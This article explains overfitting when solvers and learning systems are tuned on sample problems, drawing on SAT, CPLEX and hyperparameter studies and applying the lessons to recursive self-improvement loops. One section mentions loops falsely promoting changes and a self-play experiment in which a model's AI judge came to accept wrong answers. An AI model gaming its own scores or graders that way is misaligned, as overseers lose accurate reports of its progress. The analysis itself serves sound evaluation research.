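# Overfitting in systems that tune their own solvers, and what it predicts about recursive self-improvement

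## What it means for an optimizer to overfit the problems it was tuned on

Programs that solve hard problems usually have parts of their design that can be adjusted. A solver for logic formulas has settings for how often it restarts its search and which variable it tries next, and a program that trains a neural network needs a step size. Engineers once picked nearly all of these by hand. Since the 2000s they have increasingly used a second program that tries candidate designs on sample problems and returns the one that scored best. Much the same procedure now selects training rules for neural networks, heuristics written by language models, and the changes that AI agents make to their own code.

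The procedure's weak point is overfitting. A machine-learning model overfits when it does well on the data it learned from and worse on new data. A solver tuned on sample problems can do the same. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) call this over-tuning in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*. The search finds settings that perform strongly on the tuning problems but do not generalize to others.

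### Tuning as a search problem

The target system is the program being improved, and an instance is one problem it runs on. For a SAT solver, an instance is a logic formula, and the solver must find true-or-false values for the variables that make the whole formula true, or establish that none exist. The instance distribution is the population that instances come from, such as all the formulas a chip designer will need to check next year. A meta-optimizer is a procedure that searches for a better target system by scoring candidates on instances. The tuning set consists of the instances used to score candidates and decide which ones to keep. A held-out set consists of instances that had no influence on any choice during the search.

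Eggensperger and colleagues describe a case in which the gains from tuning carried over to held-out instances. They tuned 75 settings of the solver Clasp on encodings of N-Rooks, a chessboard puzzle, using 484 instances for tuning and holding out 351. Their meta-optimizer, SMAC, repeatedly picked a configuration (one complete choice of settings) and an instance, ran Clasp for at most 300 seconds, and recorded its performance, keeping the best configuration so far. Clasp became much faster on both sets, and configurations ranked almost identically on the two, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

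In symbols, write $\theta$ for a candidate, $i$ for an instance, $D$ for the instance distribution and $c(\theta,i)$ for the cost of running $\theta$ on $i$, such as the running time or the number of wrong answers. The aim, as Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, formalize it, is to find the $\theta$ with the lowest expected cost over the whole distribution:

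$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim D}\,[\,c(\theta,i)\,]$$

Nobody can compute $J$, because $D$ is unknown and most of its instances lie in the future. The meta-optimizer minimizes an average over the $n$ instances of the tuning set in its place:

$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c(\theta,i_j)$$

For a single candidate fixed in advance, this substitute is fair. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration*, prove that the average is an unbiased estimate of the true cost, so long as the tuning instances come at random from $D$. The bias enters when the search takes the minimum. If $\hat\theta$ is the candidate with the lowest tuning score, then

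$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\hat\theta)\big]\;\le\;\min_\theta J(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\theta)\big]$$

The left-hand step holds because the lowest score is never above the score of the truly best candidate, which is right on average. The right-hand step holds because no candidate is better than the best one. So, on average, the winner looks at least as good as the best candidate really is, but it is usually worse than that.

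A good tuning score can mislead in four ways. The winning candidate may have scored well by chance. The search may have reused the same instances so often that its candidates are tailored to them. The instances encountered in use may come from a different distribution. Or the cost $c$ may measure the wrong thing. A held-out set from the same distribution reveals the first two problems but not the last two.

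### Lucky selection: a hundred equal candidates

Suppose a meta-optimizer compares 100 candidates, each of which solves 50% of the problems in $D$. It scores each candidate on its own random sample of 100 instances, so the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. Most candidates score between 45% and 55%, but the search reports only the highest score. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate should score about $50+2.51\times5=62.5\%$. That candidate still solves only 50% of fresh instances on average, so the apparent gain of 12.5 points is entirely sampling noise.

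The size of the false gain depends on two numbers, which the table varies under the same assumptions (entries are in percentage points).

| Candidates | 100 instances each | 400 instances each | 1,600 instances each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

Four times as many instances halve the false gain. A hundred times as many candidates, from 100 to 10,000, raise it by only about half. Liu and colleagues derive the same pattern as a guarantee. With $N$ candidates and one run on each of $n$ instances, the true cost exceeds the tuning score, for all candidates at once and with probability at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

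$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2C\ln(N/\delta)}{3n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of a single run's cost among the candidates and $C$ is the range of possible costs. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. They checked the formula on four tuning problems, each with 500 configurations, and the error on the best-scoring configuration roughly followed the predicted curves. That is encouraging for large searches, provided the tuning set is large too.

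A log of such a search can look like steady progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a loop that replaces its current system whenever a proposal scores higher, in the case where no proposal is actually better. With 99 proposals and independent errors, the loop still accepts 4.2 changes on average, and its reported gain is the same 2.51 standard errors.

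Two features of real searches make the problem less severe than in the example. First, candidates usually face the same instances, so an instance that is hard for all of them lowers every score without changing the ranking. Only instances that one candidate solves and another fails can create a false lead. Second, real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the rule for a simple normal model: if true quality varies among candidates with variance $s^2$ and their separate measurement errors have variance $e^2$, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. Suppose true success rates in the example vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, equal to the standard error. The winner among 100 then leads by about 17.7 points, and half of that lead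 is real, so choosing the top scorer is still the right decision even though its score overstates its success rate.

The genuine share of a winner's measured lead varies widely in practice. Hu and Tang measured it in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as question classification. With 16 instances per comparison, the winner's lead on held-out instances was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

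### Adaptive reuse

Most meta-optimizers generate candidates in rounds, whereas the hundred candidates above all existed before any were scored. The candidates in round five are derived from the winners of rounds one to four, which were all chosen by their scores on the same tuning set. Features that scored well by luck in one round therefore carry over to the next, and the search drifts toward candidates that suit the particular instances in that set.

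Hu and Tang tested this in a study with a plan fixed in advance. In each round, a loop proposed four rewrites of an instruction, scored them on the same tuning set, and kept the best if it beat the current one. The final instruction's tuning score exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out instances by 13 to 20 points with 16 tuning instances, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The examples of failure that guided the rewriting came from a separate pool, so the excess came from repeated scoring and not from a model that had seen the questions used for scoring.

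A tuning set can also have too few seeds, which are easy to overlook. A seed is the starting number that controls the random choices many solvers make. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned the solver Saps on one formula, so only the seeds differed between training and testing. The SMAC variant that used a single seed quickly reached the best tuning score of all the SMAC variants, but its performance did not carry over to 1,000 other seeds.

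A held-out set reveals overfitting in all these cases, but only as long as the search doesn't use it. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend using the tuning set to choose among the results of several tuning runs, then running only the chosen configuration on the test instances. Testing all of them and reporting the best turns the test instances into a second tuning set. This mistake is common. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that only 60% reported an evaluation on tasks that had played no part in selection. Statistical methods can limit the harm from reusing a benchmark, but they have drawbacks.

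### Distribution shift and flawed scores

Settings can be well tuned for one population of problems and poor for another. Eggensperger and colleagues reconstructed an earlier experiment on the solver Lingeling, in which the tuning set contained the easier industrial formulas and the test set contained those that reference solvers had failed to solve in time. SMAC made Lingeling faster on the easy formulas, but the improvement did not generalize to the hard ones. Across the tuned configurations, scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.99 for Clasp on N-Rooks. Exposing this required a run on hard formulas, since even held-out easy ones could not have shown it.

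Hardware can change between tuning and use, just as problems can. The same researchers tuned three solvers on Amazon's cloud machines. Minisat-HACK-999ED ranked first there, but last when they ran the same tuned configurations on a university cluster.

A flawed score is harder to catch, because it can reward the same fault on every instance. In 2012 Eggensperger and colleagues' group tuned the SAT solver Glucose for speed and quickly found settings that seemed to beat the state of the art on industrial formulas. But the settings triggered a bug that made Glucose declare some solvable formulas unsolvable, and a wrong answer can take less time than a right one. When the researchers later reconstructed the episode, the faulty settings also looked excellent on new test instances, because Glucose's answers were scored without being checked. The fault showed up only when a separate program checked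 them.

Chen and colleagues express this as a formula. Let $b$ be the part of a candidate's tuning score that comes from a systematic fault in the grader, such as a bias toward long answers, and let $\lambda$ be the degree to which the held-out grader shares that fault. If the other errors average out, the held-out gain overstates the true gain by $\lambda$ times the rise in $b$ during the search. Collecting more held-out instances does not help, because their number does not appear in the formula. Lowering $\lambda$ does help, but it requires a different kind of check, such as a program that verifies the answer, a fixed set of labels, or a panel of people. A second AI judge may not be different enough. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which a model's judge came to accept wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted.

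### Optimism gap and transfer ratio

Two measures make cases from different fields comparable. The optimism gap is the gain on the tuning set minus the gain on fresh instances from the same distribution. The transfer ratio is the gain on new instances divided by the gain on the tuning set. In the example of the hundred equal candidates, the gap is 12.5 points and the ratio is zero.

Hu and Tang's results for GEPA, a program that improves the instructions given to a language model, show why neither the gap nor the transfer ratio is enough alone. GEPA chose among candidates by their scores on 16 instances. On a question-classification task, the gain was 38.8 points on those instances and 19.2 on held-out ones. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. The gaps are similar, at 19.6 and 17.6 points, but the transfer ratios are 0.49 and 0.06, so about half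 of the first gain carried over to held-out instances and almost none of the second did. On school mathematics problems, which the model already answered correctly 95% of the time, GEPA showed a gain of 6.2 points, but the program it chose was 0.9 points worse on held-out instances, which makes the ratio negative.

The ratio varies widely when the tuning gain is small, and if the new instances come from another distribution, a low value may reflect the shift more than any overfitting. New instances also add noise. Hu and Tang found that using 64 held-out instances removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

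### Loops that score their own changes

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a system's accepted changes to itself shape how it makes the next changes. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates the thesis as a chain in which each machine builds a smarter version of itself, and asks what return each round of investment brings. Researchers later studied that question with growth models.

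Good's argument assumes that each new design is better than the last. A working loop has to establish this, and it has no more access to the true objective $J$ than SMAC had. It usually proposes a change, runs the changed system on a finite set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. This makes the loop a meta-optimizer, though an unusual one because its target system includes itself. All four failures can occur in it. Its characteristic error is false promotion, which means accepting a change that scores better on the tuning set but is no better on the underlying distribution.

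Such errors could matter more in self-improving systems than in solver tuning, for two reasons. First, when SMAC picks a bad configuration for Clasp, SMAC itself doesn't change, but a self-improving system may install a false promotion in its own improver, the part that generates every later proposal. Second, improvers take longer to score. One instance for a SAT solver is one formula, which takes seconds or minutes, whereas one instance for an improver is a whole run of improvement. Samples are therefore small. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the full loop.

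This does not show whether the errors are large. Clasp's gains on N-Rooks carried over almost perfectly to unseen problems, and self-improving systems may do as well if they have many varied tasks and valid scores. The open questions are how much of the gain these systems measure on their tuning sets remains on unseen problems, and whether that is enough to make the next round of improvement better than the last.

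## Automatic parameter tuning of SAT and integer-programming solvers

Researchers have tested tuned solvers on held-out problems since the 2000s, so there is now considerable evidence on how much of the gain measured during tuning carries over to new problems. Much of this evidence concerns SAT and integer-programming solvers.

Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software. For example, they can write a formula so that any values that make it true describe an input that makes a circuit misbehave. Many solvers pick a variable, guess its value and work out what follows. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver records a clause that rules out the combination that caused it, then backs up. From time to time it restarts, keeping the clauses it has recorded. Local-search solvers instead start by giving every variable a value, then flip values one at a time to repair the parts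 of the formula that are false.

Integer-programming solvers look for the cheapest plan that meets a list of constraints, where some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. A common method drops the whole-number requirement, solves the easier problem, and splits the problem in two when a quantity that must be whole comes out fractional.

Each step involves choices, and no single choice is best on all problems, so solver developers leave many of them open as parameters. In *ParamILS*, Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2009) counted 159 settings in version 10 of the commercial integer-programming solver CPLEX, 81 of which affect its search. Developers pick defaults that work reasonably well on all kinds of problems. Someone who solves only one kind can often do much better by tuning the parameters for it, and most of the gains below come from this specialization.

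### Tuning by local search

People often tune a solver by changing one setting at a time and keeping the changes that help. ParamILS, which dates from 2007, automates this habit and adds a way out of dead ends:

1. Score the default configuration and ten random ones, and start from the best.
2. Try changes to single parameters in random order. Accept the first that helps, and repeat until no single change does.
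3. Make three random changes at once, then repeat step 2 from there.
4. Keep the new stopping point if it is at least as good as the old one, and otherwise go back. Return to step 3 until time runs out, with a 1% chance each round of jumping to a random configuration.

The program also needs a rule for deciding which of two configurations is better. The simplest version, BasicILS, runs both on the same fixed number of instances with the same seeds. With one instance per comparison, the search was fast, but on graph-coloring problems it picked settings for the solver Saps that did worse on held-out instances than the default. With 100 instances, the search was slow but gave good results.

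FocusedILS varies the number of runs per configuration. When it compares two configurations, it gives extra runs to the one with fewer, until one of them has at least as many runs as the other and does at least as well on the runs they share. A challenger that wins then gets one bonus run for each configuration tried since the last improvement. A configuration that stays in the lead is therefore tested on more and more instances, and one that got there by luck is likely to lose its place. Hutter and colleagues prove that FocusedILS finds the best configuration if it runs forever, but with a finite tuning set this means the best configuration for that set.

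ParamILS stops bad configurations early, which is called capping, because they would otherwise use most of the computing time. Suppose the current leader solves 100 instances in a total of 10 seconds. If a challenger spends more than 10 seconds on the first instance, it can't be faster overall, so ParamILS stops the run. A more aggressive form of capping drops any configuration that is clearly more than twice as slow as the best one found so far.

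SMAC, the meta-optimizer in Eggensperger and colleagues' experiments, differs from ParamILS mainly in how it picks configurations to try. It uses the runs made so far to fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the settings, then tries configurations that look promising under the model. The model can also use features of each instance, such as its number of clauses. SMAC handles numerical settings directly, whereas ParamILS needs a list of allowed values for each.

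### CPLEX on new problems and longer runs

Hutter and colleagues tuned up to 63 CPLEX parameters, which allow about $1.4\times10^{37}$ configurations, on five sets of problems. They used half of each set for tuning and held out the rest. They limited each CPLEX run to 300 seconds. They ran the tuner, FocusedILS, ten times per set, for two days each time, and kept the configuration with the best tuning score. The table gives average times in seconds on the held-out half, counting each unsolved problem as 3,000 seconds.

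| Problems | Size of set | Default | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auctions | 2,000 | 72 | 10.5 |
| Assigning jobs to machines | 343 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Planning production lots | 100 | 712 | 23.4 |
| Knapsack problems | 120 | 64.8 | 1.2 |
| Quadratic programs from RNA research | 2,000 | 969 | 525 |

Tuning helped on all five sets, including the production problems, which had only 50 instances for tuning. This is impressive because CPLEX's makers had put a lot of effort into the defaults. The penalty for unsolved instances inflates some of the ratios. With a limit of an hour per instance, and counting only instances that both versions solved, the average speedup on the knapsack problems was 23-fold, compared with 54-fold based on the table.

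Individual tuning runs were less reliable than the results in the table suggest. In one of the ten runs on the knapsack problems, aggressive capping cut off every CPLEX run, and FocusedILS returned a configuration that solved none of the held-out instances. Selecting the configuration with the best tuning score from the ten runs avoided this failure.

On the quadratic programs, the tuned configuration did well on new instances under the 300-second limit, but its advantage did not carry over when Hutter and colleagues allowed 3,600 seconds. The tuning score did not measure performance beyond 300 seconds, so an instance that needed 301 seconds received the same score as one that needed a week.

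Transfer ratios can be calculated for five smaller scenarios, which have a limit of five seconds per run. The table below uses Hutter and colleagues' averages over 25 runs of BasicILS, with 100 tuning instances and no capping. Gains are in seconds, and an unsolved instance counts as 50 seconds. Quasigroup completion means filling in a partly completed Latin square.

| Solver and problem | Gain on tuning set | Gain on held-out set | Transfer ratio |
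|---|---|---|---|
| Saps, graph coloring | 19.6 | 19.8 | 1.01 |
| CPLEX, small auctions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Saps, quasigroup completion | 9.5 | 8.1 | 0.85 |
| Spear, quasigroup completion | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Spear, graph coloring | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.42 |

The tuned solver beat the default on held-out instances in every row, but about half of the measured gain for Spear, a guess-and-deduce solver, was not real. Hutter and colleagues describe both sets of problems as quite heterogeneous for this kind of solver, so 100 instances were probably too few to represent them.

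### The 2014 challenge

SAT competitions normally run every solver with its default settings. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest, held in 2013 and 2014, whose organizers first tuned each solver to each family of formulas. The 2014 edition had ten solvers, each with between 1 and 323 parameters, and 12 families of formulas. Solvers entered only some of the tracks, so there were 72 solver-family pairs. For each pair, the organizers tuned the solver with SMAC, ParamILS and, where compatible, the genetic algorithm GGA. They picked the configuration with the best score on the whole tuning set and ran only that one on 250 to 351 held-out formulas.

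In 37 of the 72 pairings, tuning reduced the number of held-out formulas that the solver failed to solve within 300 seconds. The number stayed the same in 30 pairings and rose in 5. In half of the 30 unchanged pairings, the solver solved either all of the formulas or none of them, both before and after tuning. The 37 improvements removed 975 timeouts in total, and the 5 setbacks added 15. Slightly more than half of the 975 came from one family of random formulas, where two solvers went from solving none of the 250 formulas to all of them. One of the two, ProbSAT, needed less than two seconds per formula on average after tuning.

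Two of the five setbacks occurred on LABS, a family of formulas about binary sequences that bear little resemblance to shifted copies of themselves. Clasp's timeouts on the held-out LABS formulas rose from 87 with the default configuration to 93 after tuning. This was partly because the search was too short, since timeouts on the tuning set also rose, from 86 to 87. A configuration can win on the instances it has faced so far and still be worse on the full set. After the contest, Hutter and colleagues ran SMAC another 32 times, for ten days each. The extra search cut timeouts on the tuning set to 83, but held-out timeouts were 88, one more than with the default. With about 350 formulas in each set, these differences are tiny. The longer search probably didn't make Clasp worse, but its gain on the tuning set did not carry over to the held-out formulas.

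Tuning cut Clasp's timeouts on N-Rooks from 81 to none, but LABS was much harder. To find out why, Hutter and colleagues scored 100 random Clasp configurations on both families. About 20% beat the default on N-Rooks, and none did on LABS. Over all 100, tuning and held-out scores agreed almost as well on LABS as on N-Rooks, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Among the best 20%, the correlation was still 0.98 on N-Rooks but fell to 0.49 on LABS. Tuning scores on LABS could separate good settings from bad ones, but they were much worse at separating good settings from slightly better ones, which a search must do once it starts from a strong default. Hu and Tang's rule for the genuine share of a winner's lead also implies that the less the candidates differ in true quality, the more of that lead is noise.

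The contest results differ from those for the quadratic programs. Hutter and colleagues reran the industrial track with a limit of 5,000 seconds, using configurations they had tuned with a limit of 300 seconds. All six solvers had fewer timeouts than with their default settings. The gain was smaller than at the short limit, with tuning removing 43 of 549 timeouts compared with 94 of 800.

### Over-tuning pitfalls and their remedies

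Eggensperger and colleagues use LABS as one of their examples of over-tuning, and they recommend a precaution for each form it takes.

Over-tuning to the instances is the most common kind. The remedy is a large tuning set that resembles the problems the solver will later be used on. They suggest that 50 instances may be enough if the problems are very similar, but that fairly varied problems need at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000. The default configuration should be able to solve roughly three quarters of the instances within the time limit, because instances that no configuration can solve don't help the search compare configurations. Dropping all the hard instances is risky, as the Lingeling experiment showed.

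Random seeds are easier to deal with because generating new ones is trivial. In the experiment that tuned Saps on a single formula, searches with 10 or 100 fixed seeds were slower than the search with one seed but generalized better. SMAC's standard method, which gives more seeds to the more promising configurations, was fast and generalized best. Eggensperger and colleagues also warn against treating the seed itself as a parameter to tune.

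Extra seeds cannot make up for too few instances, however. Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable way to spend $N$ runs of a configuration is to spread them evenly over all $K$ tuning instances. When $N$ is a multiple of $K$, the variance of the resulting score is

$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K}$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between runs on the same instance and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between instances. More runs shrink the first term, but only more instances shrink the second.

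Some solvers are sensitive to the machine they run on, for instance because their speed depends on the size of the processor's cache. Eggensperger and colleagues advise checking for this by running several configurations on both the tuning machine and the machine where the solver will be used. However, an earlier preliminary study found that settings tuned in the cloud can work well elsewhere.

Instances in a mixed set may need very different settings, in which case no amount of tuning will find a single configuration that is good on all of them. The remedy is a portfolio, which keeps several configurations and chooses among them for each instance.

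Most of these precautions take extra computing time, and none guarantees a good result. Eggensperger and colleagues acknowledge that over-tuning is hard to rule out by design, and that researchers can measure it only by testing on held-out instances after the search ends.

### Overtuning in machine learning

Machine-learning programs have similar parameters, called hyperparameters, such as the size of a neural network. People usually tune them by training a model with each candidate setting on part of the data and comparing the models on another part, the validation data. Eggensperger and colleagues point out that a single validation set amounts to a single instance, so one would expect more overfitting here than with solvers, which are typically tuned on hundreds of instances.

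Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed published data from seven earlier studies to see how often it happens. Their definition follows the leaders of a search. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be a configuration's error on new data. Overtuning at time $t$ is

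$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

This is the error the search would have avoided by keeping its best earlier leader. It differs from the optimism gap, which can be large even when the search has picked the right configuration.

To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues divide this quantity by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has an error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final choice has 16%. Overtuning is 1 point and the largest improvement is 5 points, so relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

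They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and a relative value below 0.1 in 70%. In about 10% the value exceeded 1, meaning the search picked a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable when there is almost nothing to gain. Across all runs, a little more than half ended with a better configuration than they began with, and about 6% ended with a worse one even though a real improvement was available. In the rest, tuning made little difference or did harm that wasn't measured.

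One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%. To identify the causes, Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each. The learning method mattered most. Switching from Elastic Net, a simple linear method, to CatBoost, a flexible one that combines many decision trees, multiplied the odds of overtuning by about 5. Having 5,000 data points for tuning instead of 500 cut the odds by almost half. Replacing the single validation set with repeated cross-validation, which rotates the data used for validation and averages the scores, reduced them slightly less. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect leveled off. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it also prevents the search from finding configurations that really are better.

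These were random searches, in which no trial depends on earlier scores. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn tested whether a search that learns from its scores overfits more. They compared random search with SMAC3, a later version of SMAC, on 64 datasets. At each step, they measured how far validation scores exceeded test scores, averaged over all the configurations proposed at that step, not just the best ones. Selecting a lucky configuration cannot affect this average, so any rise during the search must come from adaptive reuse of the validation data. With SMAC3, the average gap rose significantly on 41 of 48 classification datasets but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

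A larger validation set did not fix this. On one dataset, validation overstated the accuracy of SMAC3's final configuration by 1.1 times as much as random search's with 100 examples, and by 3.3 times as much with 5,000. The extra data removed most of the overstatement caused by luck in random search, but much less of that caused by SMAC3 adapting to the validation set. SMAC3 still found better configurations than random search, so an adaptive search can overfit more and be the better choice. Schneider and colleagues saw something similar in their own data, where model-guided searches overtuned slightly more often than random ones but lost less when they did.

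### How much of the record is failure

Solver tuning usually worked, and its gains were far larger than its losses. A tuned solver was sometimes tens or hundreds of times faster on new instances, while the worst setback in the 2014 challenge was six extra timeouts out of 351. However, the organizers made tuning easier by choosing families of fairly similar formulas, with at least 500 in each, partly to guard against over-tuning. The contest therefore shows what tuning can do on carefully chosen instances. The hyperparameter data, which are probably closer to everyday practice, show clearly weaker results, though severe failures are still a minority.

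Some searches failed because they had too little data or too varied a set of problems, and others because the tuned solvers were used under conditions the tuning runs had not covered. LABS shows another cause, which matters for any system meant to improve repeatedly. Once a solver is close to the best its parameters allow, the remaining gains may be smaller than the noise in the scores, in which case further search mostly finds settings that scored well by chance.

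In an early attempt at self-improvement, Hutter and colleagues used one version of ParamILS, BasicILS, to tune four parameters of another, FocusedILS. Each instance was itself a tuning task that took an hour of processor time, and there were five of them. Average performance improved on four tasks and got worse on the fifth, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Tuning gained almost nothing, even though the researchers called the hand-picked values "somewhat arbitrary" and ParamILS could make CPLEX many times faster.

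## Choosing among solvers: selectors and portfolios

A portfolio of solvers needs an algorithm selector to choose among them for each instance. The selector computes features of the instance, such as its size, and uses them to predict which solver will do best. It then runs that solver.

Researchers compare a selector with the single best solver and the virtual best solver. The single best solver has the best average performance on the training instances, and is what people would use without a selector. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that instantly picks the best solver for every instance. A useful selector performs somewhere between the two.

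### SATzilla

The best-known selector is SATzilla, which chooses among SAT solvers. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe the version that entered the 2007 SAT Competition. They ran seven existing solvers on formulas from earlier competitions. For each solver they then fitted a regression model that predicts the logarithm of its running time from 48 features. These include the number of clauses per variable, statistics on how variables and clauses connect, and the results of very short trial runs. Given a new formula, SATzilla works as follows:

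1. Run one or two solvers for a few seconds, because many formulas are easy.
2. If that fails, compute the features. This takes about three seconds for most formulas, but can take much longer for industrial ones. After 60 seconds, SATzilla gives up and runs a backup solver.
3. Predict how long each solver in the portfolio would take.
4. Run the solver with the shortest predicted time. If it crashes, run the next best.

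The method works because SAT solvers have very different strengths. The table shows the percentage of formulas that each of three solvers solved within 20 minutes, excluding formulas that none of the seven solvers could solve.

| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85 | 80 | 42 |
| Kcnfs06 | 81 | 33 | 13 |
| Eureka | 40 | 59 | 84 |

March_dl04 was the single best solver overall, yet it failed on more than half of the industrial formulas. On held-out formulas from all three categories, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average and March_dl04 took 389. This test may have been a little lenient, because some formulas had appeared in several competitions and Xu and colleagues kept the repeats when they split the data at random. Copies of the same formula could therefore appear in both the training and held-out data.

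The 2007 competition was a stricter test because other people chose the formulas. SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze against more than 30 solvers, although its components all dated from earlier years. Portfolios did so well that the SAT competition later banned them for some years to refocus attention on individual solvers.

### Where a selector can overfit

Building SATzilla meant choosing which solvers to include, and searching for the best set can overfit. Leaving out a solver can help, since SATzilla then can't pick it by mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore tried every subset of the seven solvers and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of validation formulas. For random formulas, that subset had only three solvers. A later version had 19 candidate solvers, which allow more than 500,000 subsets, and 288 ways to arrange the short runs at the start. The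 search covered only part of this space, but all the scores came from at most 1,704 validation formulas.

The learned selector can overfit too. If a few training formulas with an unusual shape happened to suit one solver, the selector may send every formula of that shape to that solver.

Neither problem seems to have hurt SATzilla much. The later version solved 97.8% of the held-out random formulas, while no single solver solved more than 78.4%. That version was trained on thousands of formulas and chose among fewer than 20 solvers.

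### How the error grows with the portfolio

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, prove how many training instances a portfolio needs. They consider a solver with one adjustable number, whose performance on any instance changes only at certain values of that number, so that a graph of it consists of at most $t$ flat pieces. The portfolio contains $\kappa$ settings of the number, and the search learns both the portfolio and the selector from $n$ instances. With high probability, average performance on the training instances differs from expected performance on new ones by at most

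$$\tilde O\left(H\sqrt{\frac{\bar d+\kappa\log t}{n}}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the range of possible performance scores, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The Natarajan dimension $\bar d$ measures how flexibly the available selectors can sort instances into groups. For selectors that use a linear formula with $m$ features for each setting, much as SATzilla does, $\bar d$ is roughly $m\kappa$. The bound is close to the best possible, because in the worst case the error is about $H\sqrt{(\bar d+\kappa)/n}$.

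Even a perfect selector, one that always runs the best member of its portfolio, would not remove the $\kappa$ term. The search must still choose the portfolio, and with $M$ settings available, there are up to $M^\kappa$ ways to fill its $\kappa$ places. Each way is a candidate with its own score on the training set. The error in Liu and colleagues' guarantee grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so here it is of order $\sqrt{\kappa\ln M/n}$.

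Balcan and colleagues' worst case is a more concrete example of this. They divide the instances into $\kappa$ groups and fix the rule for assigning instances to groups in advance, so the selector has nothing to learn. Each group still needs its own setting, and instances in one group don't help find the right setting for another. The search in effect tunes each setting separately on about $n/\kappa$ instances. A portfolio of ten settings would therefore need about ten times as many instances as a single setting to keep this part of the error equally small.

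With a perfect selector, adding a setting to the portfolio can inflate the training score but cannot worsen performance on new instances, because the selector always picks the best setting for each instance. A learned selector may pick the added setting when another would do better, so a larger portfolio can perform worse on new instances.

Balcan and colleagues observed this harm when they tuned one CPLEX parameter on a mixture of two kinds of auction problems. They measured the size of CPLEX's search tree on 10,000 new instances. With 200,000 training instances, test results kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten settings, though the gap between training and test results widened. With 100 or 1,000 training instances, they tried portfolios of up to 20 settings, and test results got worse beyond a certain portfolio size. The same trade-off applies to portfolios of heuristics written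 by language models.

### The competitions of 2015 and 2017

Two competitions tested selectors on a wider range of problems. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) report the share of the gap between the single best and virtual best solvers that each selector left open. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 matches the single best solver, and anything higher is worse. Each competition had eight entries. The winners scored 0.37 in 2015 and 0.38 in 2017, by slightly different measures, so both closed more than 60% of the gap.

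Two entries in 2017 did much worse than the single best solver. AS-RF scored 2.10 and AS-ASL 2.51, and on one set of optimization problems both scored about 8. AS-ASL built its model with an automated tuning program, whereas AS-RF used a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. These results look like overfitting, but the organizers published only test scores, so it is unclear how well the two did in training. A bug can also worsen a score, as it did for another entry, \*Zilla, which scored 0.93 with the bug and 0.57 without it.

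More tuning brought little benefit. AutoFolio, which searches over selection methods and their settings, improved only from 0.390 to 0.375 when the organizers gave it 48 hours per problem set instead of 12. The 2017 winner, ASAP.v2, always ran three solvers briefly before making its main choice. Its successor, ASAP.v3, tuned the number of solvers for each problem set and came second, with 0.40. Each version beat the other on four of the 11 problem sets and they tied on three, so the tuning probably made no real difference.

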